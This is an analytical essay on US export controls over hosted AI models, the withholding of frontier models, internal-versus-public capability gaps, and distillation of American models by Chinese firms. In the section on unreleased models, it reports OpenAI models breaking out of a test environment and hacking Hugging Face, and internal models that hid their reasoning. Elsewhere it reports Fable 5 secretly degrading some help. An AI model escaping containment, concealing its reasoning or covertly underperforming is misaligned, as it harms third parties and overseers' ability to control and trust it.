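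The statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The statute fits a new kind of AI model better than the military-intelligence rule does, and it is not limited to particular countries. But both provisions apply to exports, reexports and transfers, so neither helps Commerce unless a foreigner who uses a hosted model has received something that counts as an export.

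### What a user receives

Under the deemed-export rule, Anthropic exports technology or source code if it releases either to a foreign person in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt is a release. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is merely having potential access to the technology in it. For example, a foreign visitor can walk past a factory machine without learning how to build one. Similarly, someone who uses Fable sees its answers but not the weights, architecture or source code behind them.

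The main precedents for users abroad are BIS's cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Companies have relied on them for hosted software as well as rented chips, provided no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. An agency can change its interpretation of the law, but a private letter to one company is a strange way to do it.

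BIS was more cautious in November, when its rule on rented chips avoided treating the rental itself as an export. The cases differ because a customer who rents chips receives computing time, while a model's user may receive useful technical information. Still, BIS had several months and a public rulemaking in which to claim general power over remote access, but it relied on its power over physical goods instead.

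Mayer Brown treats the pending Remote Access Security Act as further evidence that Commerce lacked the power it claimed. That evidence is weak because only the House had passed the bill, and legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt about existing law.

Commerce's best argument may be distillation. If a Chinese company can reproduce much of what Fable does by asking it enough questions, then hosted access gives away more than the individual answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the mere possibility of reconstructing something does not count as releasing it. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code.

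That comparison has two weaknesses. The exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States, so it does not cover Anthropic's customers abroad. And a company that distils a model only needs to build something that behaves similarly, not recover the original weights, which may be much easier than reconstructing a program. Even so, distillation takes a very large number of answers, so the risk of it could justify limits on suspicious accounts or request volume, but not a ban on a foreign student who asks ten questions about chemistry homework.

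### Was Fable already published?

The EAR do not cover published software, which generally means software made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The Harvard Law Review essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception because Fable was open to the public. The exception clearly helps open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy. It fits Fable less well, because people could use the model but not obtain a copy. Mythos 5 is very unlikely to qualify, because only selected organisations had access to it.

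The publication exception becomes more relevant under Commerce's theory that answering a prompt releases the model. On that theory, Anthropic had already released Fable to the public on a huge scale, and Commerce would have to explain why that was not publication. If answering a prompt is not a release, Fable remains unpublished, but there is no deemed export to control. Commerce could respond that Anthropic's terms of service restrict passing the model on, so this may not defeat its theory. But the rules concern copies of software, which makes them awkward to apply to a service that doesn't give users a copy.

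### Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both consider weights the easiest thing to control and doubt that ordinary use of a hosted model is an export. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky, while the essay called the legal basis "novel and uncertain". This difference may partly reflect timing. Rozenshtein published his article on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he could assess what export law might allow, but not which provisions Commerce had chosen or how it had worded the order.

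The essay has the better argument about the order as written, but Rozenshtein's account is more useful for thinking about what Commerce could do next time. A letter that named specific outputs, explained which controlled items they supported and limited the countries involved would be much easier to defend.

Commerce could also have published a control in category 0Y521, a temporary part of the control list for items that have no permanent entry yet. Mayer Brown suggests that such an entry could set technical limits for every developer. This would have weakened the complaint that the government was singling out one company, but it would not have settled what counts as a release.

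Sanctions law covers more kinds of transactions than export controls do, and the Treasury already uses it to bar some cloud services to Russia. But the law specially protects "informational materials", which could include an AI model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it would have had more trouble acting within an evening.

### The deleted entry for weights

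The Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of certain advanced closed models under entry 4E091, with the threshold set at 10²⁶ training operations. Open-weight models were exempt. The bureau also told cloud companies to treat a request for help training a model that the entry would cover as a warning sign if the customer had a Chinese parent company.

The entry formally stayed on the control list until the November rule deleted it, although the Harvard Law Review essay treats it as gone by June 2026. Commerce could have revived the entry when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but doing so would have had little effect on hosted access.

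The threshold was already becoming a poor measure of capability, and would reportedly have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A threshold based on capability tests would have been harder to administer but closer to what worried officials in June.

With 4E091 gone, weights that are subject to the EAR and match no other entry would presumably be EAR99, so most exports of them would need no licence. Commerce has claimed power over a foreigner's chat with a model, yet it has removed the only entry written for the weights, which let someone run the model independently. It can still send another letter about weights, and that letter would probably have a stronger legal basis than the one in June. But BIS can only send a letter to stop a transfer if it knows about the transfer in advance.

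### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American firm with Canadian developers, sued the government on June 23 (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). The firm had a contract to use Fable 5, which it called "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and prevent its enforcement. Legion argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its outputs were protected informational materials.

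The case was hard to win quickly. The Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies, so Legion had to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. The government could also have argued that Anthropic, not Commerce, had cut off Legion's American staff.

Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the court had no order left to cancel. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether the order was legal. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute has ended, but they can continue if the government might do the same thing again. Lutnick's explicit right to reimpose the controls would help Legion argue that it might. Without a ruling, Anthropic or another developer that receives such a letter would have to decide within hours whether to obey an order of doubtful legality or risk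 criminal penalties, and would almost certainly obey.

### Voluntary review and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the order, President Trump had chosen a gentler approach. In his executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which officials would help select.

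The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public. A developer that follows the process may therefore spend a month with the government and then more time with partners, which the order does not limit. An earlier draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

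The order also states that nothing in its section on reviewing models authorises compulsory licensing. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to impose a licence requirement. This did not strictly contradict the order, which created no new licensing power but left existing powers in place. Still, a developer reading the order on June 3 would have had little reason to expect what happened to Anthropic.

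On June 26, OpenAI voluntarily limited its planned release of GPT-5.6, including the strongest version, Sol, to a small group of partners at first, at the government's request. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the process as OpenAI submitting names and officials giving feedback. OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9, after 13 days.

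Sol had not reached the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not complete one. The government therefore asked for more caution than OpenAI's rules required. OpenAI agreed but did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default.

The arrangement was arguably not entirely voluntary. When OpenAI agreed to it, Anthropic's newest public model was still offline under a government order, and OpenAI could guess what might follow a refusal. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the situation an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Customers left off the list had no published criteria to check and nobody to appeal to. Two weeks without a new model is a nuisance for a large bank, but it could lose a start-up a contract if a competitor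 is on the list.

An informal system has advantages over an export order. OpenAI could include foreign partners without proving anyone's nationality, and it never had to withdraw a model that customers were already using. Officials could also ask for a delay without first finding a legal theory. That freedom also makes the system easy to abuse, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to complain if officials ask for too much.

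The agencies had until August 1 to design the permanent framework. Outsiders can learn little about how it applies to later models because the NSA's tests are classified and the executive order does not require anyone to publish which models it covers or how long officials had them. On June 30, Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help with testing. That autumn, the administration also chose a voluntary accord with technology companies instead of new licensing rules. It now seems to prefer cooperation before release, though it can still use export controls if a developer refuses.

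Anthropic wants a law instead. In its June 12 statement, it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) similarly considers it impossible to make a model that nobody can misuse. A workable law would need to set an acceptable level of risk, which neither the June letter nor the executive order does.

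Some people hope such powers will extend further. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block hacking models might also forbid companies from fully automating AI research. Export law is badly suited to that, because if American employees use an unreleased model to build its successor inside the United States, nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything.

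### Customers and governments abroad

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Its licence requirement applied equally to British and Russian users, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. According to Axios, the shutdown set back the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and on June 30 Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for international partners.

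Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. The immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models or GPT-5.5. But a foreign company that had spent a year building its products around a model would lose far more if Washington shut off its access.

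Buying from a second American developer would protect such a company against an order aimed at one supplier, like the one in June. It would not help if Commerce restricted all the leading American models, and for a few days GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 were both unavailable to most foreign customers. Running an American model in a data centre in Frankfurt would not solve the problem either, because the weights would have left the United States, giving Commerce a clearer export to control. Its rules also cover later transfers between foreign countries.

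Training a European frontier model would provide real independence only if Europe paid for the experiments and later models as well as the first training run. A cheaper option is to run an open-weight model on local chips. By the earlier estimate, rented chips costing about $13 million a year could serve a million people. A government could do this for its civil service and keep the model running whatever the US government decided, although it would still need American-designed chips to expand.

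A government that wants that security has to accept a model some months behind the best closed ones, and further behind in hacking and cyber defence. The gap would make little difference to a tax office but might matter to an agency defending a power grid. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to keep American AI from Chinese intelligence gave allied governments another reason to consider Chinese models.

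## How companies keep stronger models from the public

In June 2026, the Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although their developer wanted to sell them. Far more often, developers restrict their own models. They release a model late, give only a few partners access, sell the public a smaller related model or a version with more safeguards, or keep the model for themselves. Depending on the case, the public may only have to wait, may get the model without some of its uses, or may have nothing as capable.

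### Delay before release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user typed in. It published only a small version with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion, to write fake news and spam or impersonate others. OpenAI then published two larger versions, followed by the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had already published a replica of the full model in August.

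The public lost only about nine months, but during that time people could not use the full model at all because OpenAI did not yet sell hosted access. The leading American developers now seldom publish the weights of their best models, so a delay usually postpones hosted access instead. Such delays can be short. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 for 13 days at the government's request.

A developer can also delay training a model. Dario Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and on protecting its weights, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's own researchers have to wait for the new model along with its customers, so the delay does not put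 the company further ahead of the public.

### A preview for partners

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and safety tests. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the company's first model card for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic gave the model's hacking ability as the reason.

For a while, the public did not have access to a much more capable model. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. On problems from the 2026 US mathematical olympiad, the scores were 97.6% and 42.3%, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic withheld the whole model because of one dangerous skill, so mathematicians and ordinary programmers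 could not use it either.

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme it describes in *Project Glasswing*, so that they could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

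Those prices were high, but many excluded companies could have paid them, so access depended more on being on Anthropic's list than on budget. At an assumed ten tokens a line, a program of 40 million lines comes to 400 million tokens, which would cost about $10,000 for the model to read once.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, though it hoped users could eventually deploy models of the same class safely. It released Fable 5 on June 9, 63 days after announcing the preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasts this release with Anthropic's earlier position that no existing safeguards were good enough. The public therefore waited about two months to use a model of this class for mathematics or ordinary programming, and still did not have access to its full hacking ability.

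### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so they differ only in what each will do for a user. Anthropic says that Fable 5's safeguards pass cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. Aperture, an anonymous wiki and therefore a weak source, reports that the safeguards also transfer work on biology, chemistry and distillation, and that all these transfers affect fewer than 5% of sessions.

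That average hides large differences between users. An accountant may never notice the safeguards, while a student learning to defend networks may trigger them constantly. Professional testers had trouble too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate the model. It also reports a fallback rate of 100% on one test, ProgramBench, which means that a score on that test measures the older model.

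Fable 5 also had safeguards against people using it to build competing models. At first, it secretly gave worse help when a request appeared to be aimed at distillation or at developing a frontier model. Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* notes that a legitimate researcher could have received bad code or a broken evaluation and never known. Anthropic later changed the safeguard on frontier development so that a weaker Opus model answers these requests, without deliberately degrading the help it gives.

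Access to the less restricted version has widened since June. Mythos 5 went mainly to organisations that already had the preview. In September, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 through what it calls trusted access programmes, with safeguards adapted to cybersecurity and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). By November, organisations in both fields could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so Anthropic doesn't charge vetted organisations more for the stronger model.

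OpenAI also uses tiered access. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, reported on September 2 that OpenAI had declared its forthcoming Astra model the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It also reported that OpenAI had limited the strongest of Astra's cybersecurity abilities to a vetted coalition. The public got Astra that month without those abilities. There is less evidence about the details of this arrangement than about Anthropic's, and it is hard to say how much an unvetted security researcher loses.

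### A smaller model trained from a larger one

A developer can train a large model, use it to train a smaller one (a technique called distillation), and release only the smaller one. When one company owns both models, the smaller one can learn from the probabilities the larger one assigns to each possible next token as well as from its answers.

Meta did this openly in April 2025, when it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and said it had trained the model partly with the help of Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model that it previewed but did not release at the time. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters for each token, and Behemoth uses 288 billion. The public got the less capable model, but generating a token with it takes only about one seventeenth as much computation. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were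 struggling to improve it enough.

Closed developers may do something similar less visibly. Anthropic uses an unreleased model called Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝"私藏核武器"，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). If Anthropic trains later public models on some of that data, its customers get some of the benefit of a model they cannot use, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

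### Models never meant for release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI first called the unreleased model a pre-release model, but then said it was an "internal-only research prototype" and "was never intended for public release", according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. After the attack OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and stopped its own researchers from using it.

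Developers build many prototypes to test ideas, and a prototype can be very good at some tasks without being a usable product, so this one's existence doesn't mean that a better assistant was ready for the public. But it was capable enough to help attack another company, and people outside OpenAI learned this only because something had gone wrong.

Anthropic revealed Model 2, a better-documented case, in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers events up to July 15. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plan to release it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for the company's own work, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview had been.

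How far Model 2 was ahead of what the public had depends on the test. On Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), it scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, which the blogger thezvi estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* to be about a month of progress. On a test of real research tasks at Anthropic, Model 2 succeeded 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 85% for the company's human researchers. thezvi suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give Model 2 some general skills because it was only for internal use. If so, a general index would understate how useful the model was for building the next one.

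A company's plan not to release a model may be a poor guide to whether the public will soon get an equally good one. Between June and September, Anthropic's best Fable model gained 4.7 points on a later version of the index. If those points are roughly comparable, the public had a model better than Model 2, at least in general ability, within about seven weeks of July 15.

Some employees now think this pattern should end. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were hard to contain in tests and sometimes hid their reasoning. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and others wanted to stop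 training them. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no figure for "many", so it is good evidence of a serious dispute but not of what most employees think.

OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, but added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Neither company announced that it would stop releasing frontier models. Mills describes one proposal to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products built with them for business, science or mathematics. Customers would get a drug candidate or a proof, but no general access to the model that produced it.

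### Measuring the internal–public gap

Until late 2026, outsiders had very little information about the models companies kept unreleased. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports evaluations that are among the most careful available, but they cover only public models. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that included an unreleased model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with his own company's figures.

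Both published pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before it receives any further training. For each piece of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next, and

loss = the average of −log(probability given to what actually came next).

A lower loss is better, and the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. If Anthropic uses natural logarithms, a loss of 0.237 means the model typically gave the correct continuation a probability of about 79%, and a loss of 0.225 means about 80%. This difference of about one percentage point matters because all of Anthropic's progress since Claude 1 in March 2023 raised that probability only from 73% to 80%.

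Kaplan (2026) presented the loss curve and capability index scores in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The table gives the values for 2026 as 凤凰网 reported them, with release dates corrected to match Anthropic's announcements.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Access | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Public | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August | Internal | 0.238 | 175.8 |
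| Fable 5.1 | September | Public | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Public | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model | September | Internal | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | Public | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November | Internal | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November internal model is the strongest that Anthropic was using, and it scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best public one. To turn this into months, one can use the pace of the public models. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, they gained 9.5 points in five months, or 1.9 a month:

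6.9 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 3.6 months.

The same calculation with loss gives 4.6 months. The internal models improved faster, gaining 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace the index gap equals only two months of progress. Measured by the index, Anthropic first had a model as good as Fable 5.2 between the August and September models, roughly two months before the public release. Loss puts the date a little earlier.

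This evidence puts the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models at about two to five months in late 2026. The low end better describes how long customers have recently waited, while the high end is a forecast of how long they will wait for the November model if public releases continue at the same pace. A single large release would shorten the wait, and the estimate would be meaningless if Anthropic decided not to release that model or anything similar.

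Loss has a serious weakness here because it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to figures in 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower index score. A company could also make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, which matters if regulators or competitors ever use loss to set limits.

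The index includes the results of reinforcement learning, but it averages many tests and can miss a large gain in one field, as it may have done with Model 2. Anthropic also changed the scale between August and December. Mythos 5 scored 161.29 in August, and Fable 5, the same underlying model, scored 169.9 in December, so subtracting an August score from a December one would show a gap even if the model were the same. Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configurations, so Fable 5.2's score probably overstates what a customer gets when safeguards pass a request to another model.

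The only measure available for OpenAI is loss, which was 0.732 for its unreleased November model and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is about as large as that between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, but nobody can reliably convert it into months. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026 without an equal acceleration in capability. OpenAI's 0.732 also cannot be compared with Anthropic's 0.225, because the two companies measured loss on different text.

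Release delays are simpler to measure, but they usually understate the gap. The 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 began when Anthropic announced the preview, not when its staff first used the model. A list of delays also leaves out models that companies never released.

Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. These results don't show how far public models lag behind internal ones, because a company may use far more computing time on one proof than any customer would, have experts guide the work, and announce only the successes. To find out what the internal model added, someone would have to give Fable 5.2 the same problem, computing time and expert help.

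OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap in mathematics may sometimes be short. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and by November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra, whose loss was 0.761. The two may be the same model or closely related, although models with equal loss can differ in skill after reinforcement learning.

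Company insiders' statements are the least precise evidence. Mills's sources call the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones, which could mean a gap of three months when models are improving quickly, or a much larger one.

Simply adding Anthropic's two to five months to the measured American lead over China would be a mistake. The sum would compare an unreleased American model with a released Chinese one, and would count toward the lead a model that no American hospital or bank can use.

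Better measurement would require access to the internal models. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who will come from several organisations, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. These evaluators could establish when each model was first used internally and test it alongside the public version. If the companies let them publish the results, this would remove most of the guesswork above.

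### Why companies hold models back

The table lists only reasons that a company has given or that reporters have attributed to it.

| What the company held back | Documented reason |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fear of misuse |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Disappointing performance |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking risk |
| Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
| Astra's strongest cyber abilities | Hacking risk |
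| OpenAI's July prototype | Built for internal research; locked away after the attack |
| Model 2 | Used for internal research and engineering; no clear reason for not releasing it |

Safety is the best-documented motive. Anthropic's conduct fits its explanation. It released the model to the public once it had safeguards for the dangerous uses, and kept only those uses for vetted customers. If it had mainly wanted to keep the model's general abilities to itself, it would not have sold Fable 5 two months later. Model 2 may have been too specialised, too dangerous, or too likely to help competitors, but these are guesses by thezvi, an outsider.

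The effect of scarce chips and serving costs is easiest to document in an older case, GPT-4.5. When OpenAI released the model in February 2025, chief executive Sam Altman called it giant and expensive and said the company was out of GPUs, the chips it runs on. Subscribers paying $200 a month got it first, and those paying $20 waited about a week. OpenAI removed it from its developer API that July. The evidence from 2026 is weaker. Aperture attributes limits on Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions to a capacity shortage, but those limits only rationed use, and anyone willing to pay more could still use the model.

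Mythos Preview may have been withheld for more than one reason. It cost more than three times as much per token as Fable 5.2 does now, and serving it to everyone in April might have been difficult even if it had been harmless. But the high price could reflect high costs, scarce chips or a wish for profit, so it does not show that any of these kept the model from the public.

Companies' secrecy toward competitors is well documented, but mostly for information about models rather than the models themselves. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic let METR examine its internal research in October 2026, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment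 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That wording could reflect a commercial worry, a safety worry, or both. A company would hide methods that speed up research whether it wanted to stay ahead or to slow the whole field down. Fable's restrictions on helping people develop frontier models are ambiguous in the same way.

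None of these cases shows a national strategy of keeping the strongest models from China. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls models like Mythos Preview tools of "national strategic consequence", but he does so to argue for compulsory safety testing. The US government has influenced who gets some models, through the delay of GPT-5.6 and its work with Anthropic on Mythos 5, but the stated concern in both cases was hacking. The companies' own restrictions also kept out most Americans, and Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to fix software used worldwide, including in China.

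## How public models pass capability to rivals

When a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights, its rivals can still see what is possible, use the model in their own research, and train their own models on its answers. This last method, distillation, may partly explain why Chinese developers have usually stayed within a year of the American frontier with much less compute. Distillation works only if rivals can get the model's answers, so releasing a model publicly can shorten a lead.

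### Training on a model's answers

Distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. The follower writes a large number of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then trains the student, which has already learned from ordinary text, to predict those answers. Clear solutions to hard problems are scarce on the internet and expensive to commission from experts, but a good teacher can produce one in seconds.

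A developer distilling its own model can use the teacher model's probabilities, but hosted access doesn't normally reveal them, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Interconnects by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. An outsider therefore learns less from each answer.

Even so, a follower may not need much text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. By the earlier rule of thumb, training a 32-billion-parameter student on that many tokens would take a single H100 about three weeks. Chip controls cannot prevent this step, though they can limit the much larger, earlier training run that produces a capable student.

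The student also has to be large enough. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% after training on R1's answers, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

A teacher model's answers don't reveal its design or training code, and the student model does not reliably inherit its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic gives no figures for this claim. If it is right, blocking answers about hacking will not fully stop hacking ability from spreading.

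The most important limit is that reinforcement learning requires a model to learn from its own attempts, and another model's attempts are a poor substitute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning and that distilled answers mainly give the student model a better starting point. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without that starting point, using reinforcement learning alone and no examples of reasoning to copy. The method worked, though less efficiently.

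A teacher model can help train a student model through reinforcement learning by writing the problems or grading the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Anthropic later reported that Alibaba had used Claude to help build the software environments in which its models practise, and neither company needed Claude's weights for this.

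### Why developers hide the reasoning

Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out its working, often at length. This text is valuable for training another model because it shows how to reach an answer. OpenAI hides its models' working, Google stopped showing Gemini's, and Anthropic now has Claude summarise its own.

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested how much a model's explanations help when another model is trained on its answers. Jiang had one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models answer 10,000 prompts and trained a smaller Qwen model on the answers. The smaller model solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems when the training answers included the working, and 31.4% when they gave only the result. Removing the explanations made no difference to its programming performance, probably because a finished program already shows most of the reasoning behind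 it.

The other defences barely worked. Heavy paraphrasing slightly raised the student's mathematics score, to 69.4%. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones made the student worse at conversation but hardly affected its mathematics or code. The two models were small and closely related, so the numbers may not apply to frontier models.

Jiang's student model trained on everything it received. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested a student that gave more weight to the most useful answers. Against the best existing defences, it was roughly 50% more accurate than one that treated all answers alike. The paper also found that students learned something from the reasoning summaries of commercial frontier models, so summaries reduce what a rival can learn but do not eliminate it. Summaries also make it harder for an honest customer to find where an answer went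 wrong.

### What American companies have reported

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In February 2026 it sent the House committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen DeepSeek employees' accounts using methods to get around its restrictions. Google described an attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts, according to an NBC News report cited in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026).

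Anthropic has published much larger numbers. On February 23, 2026, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it told lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used about 25,000 accounts for another 28.8 million exchanges. Its September report covered seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts, which cover periods of different lengths.

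| Developer | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

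The September counts add up to about 190 million, nearly twelve times the February total, although better detection may account for some of the increase. Most of the traffic came through resellers that hide who is using an account. Some also save and sell their customers' conversations with Claude, and Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations bought this way.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly showed its customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. If the allegations are true, both companies exposed their customers' secrets to Anthropic, an American company. Anthropic says it saw surveillance footage uploaded by someone probably connected to the Chinese military, and working passwords for a Russian government database.

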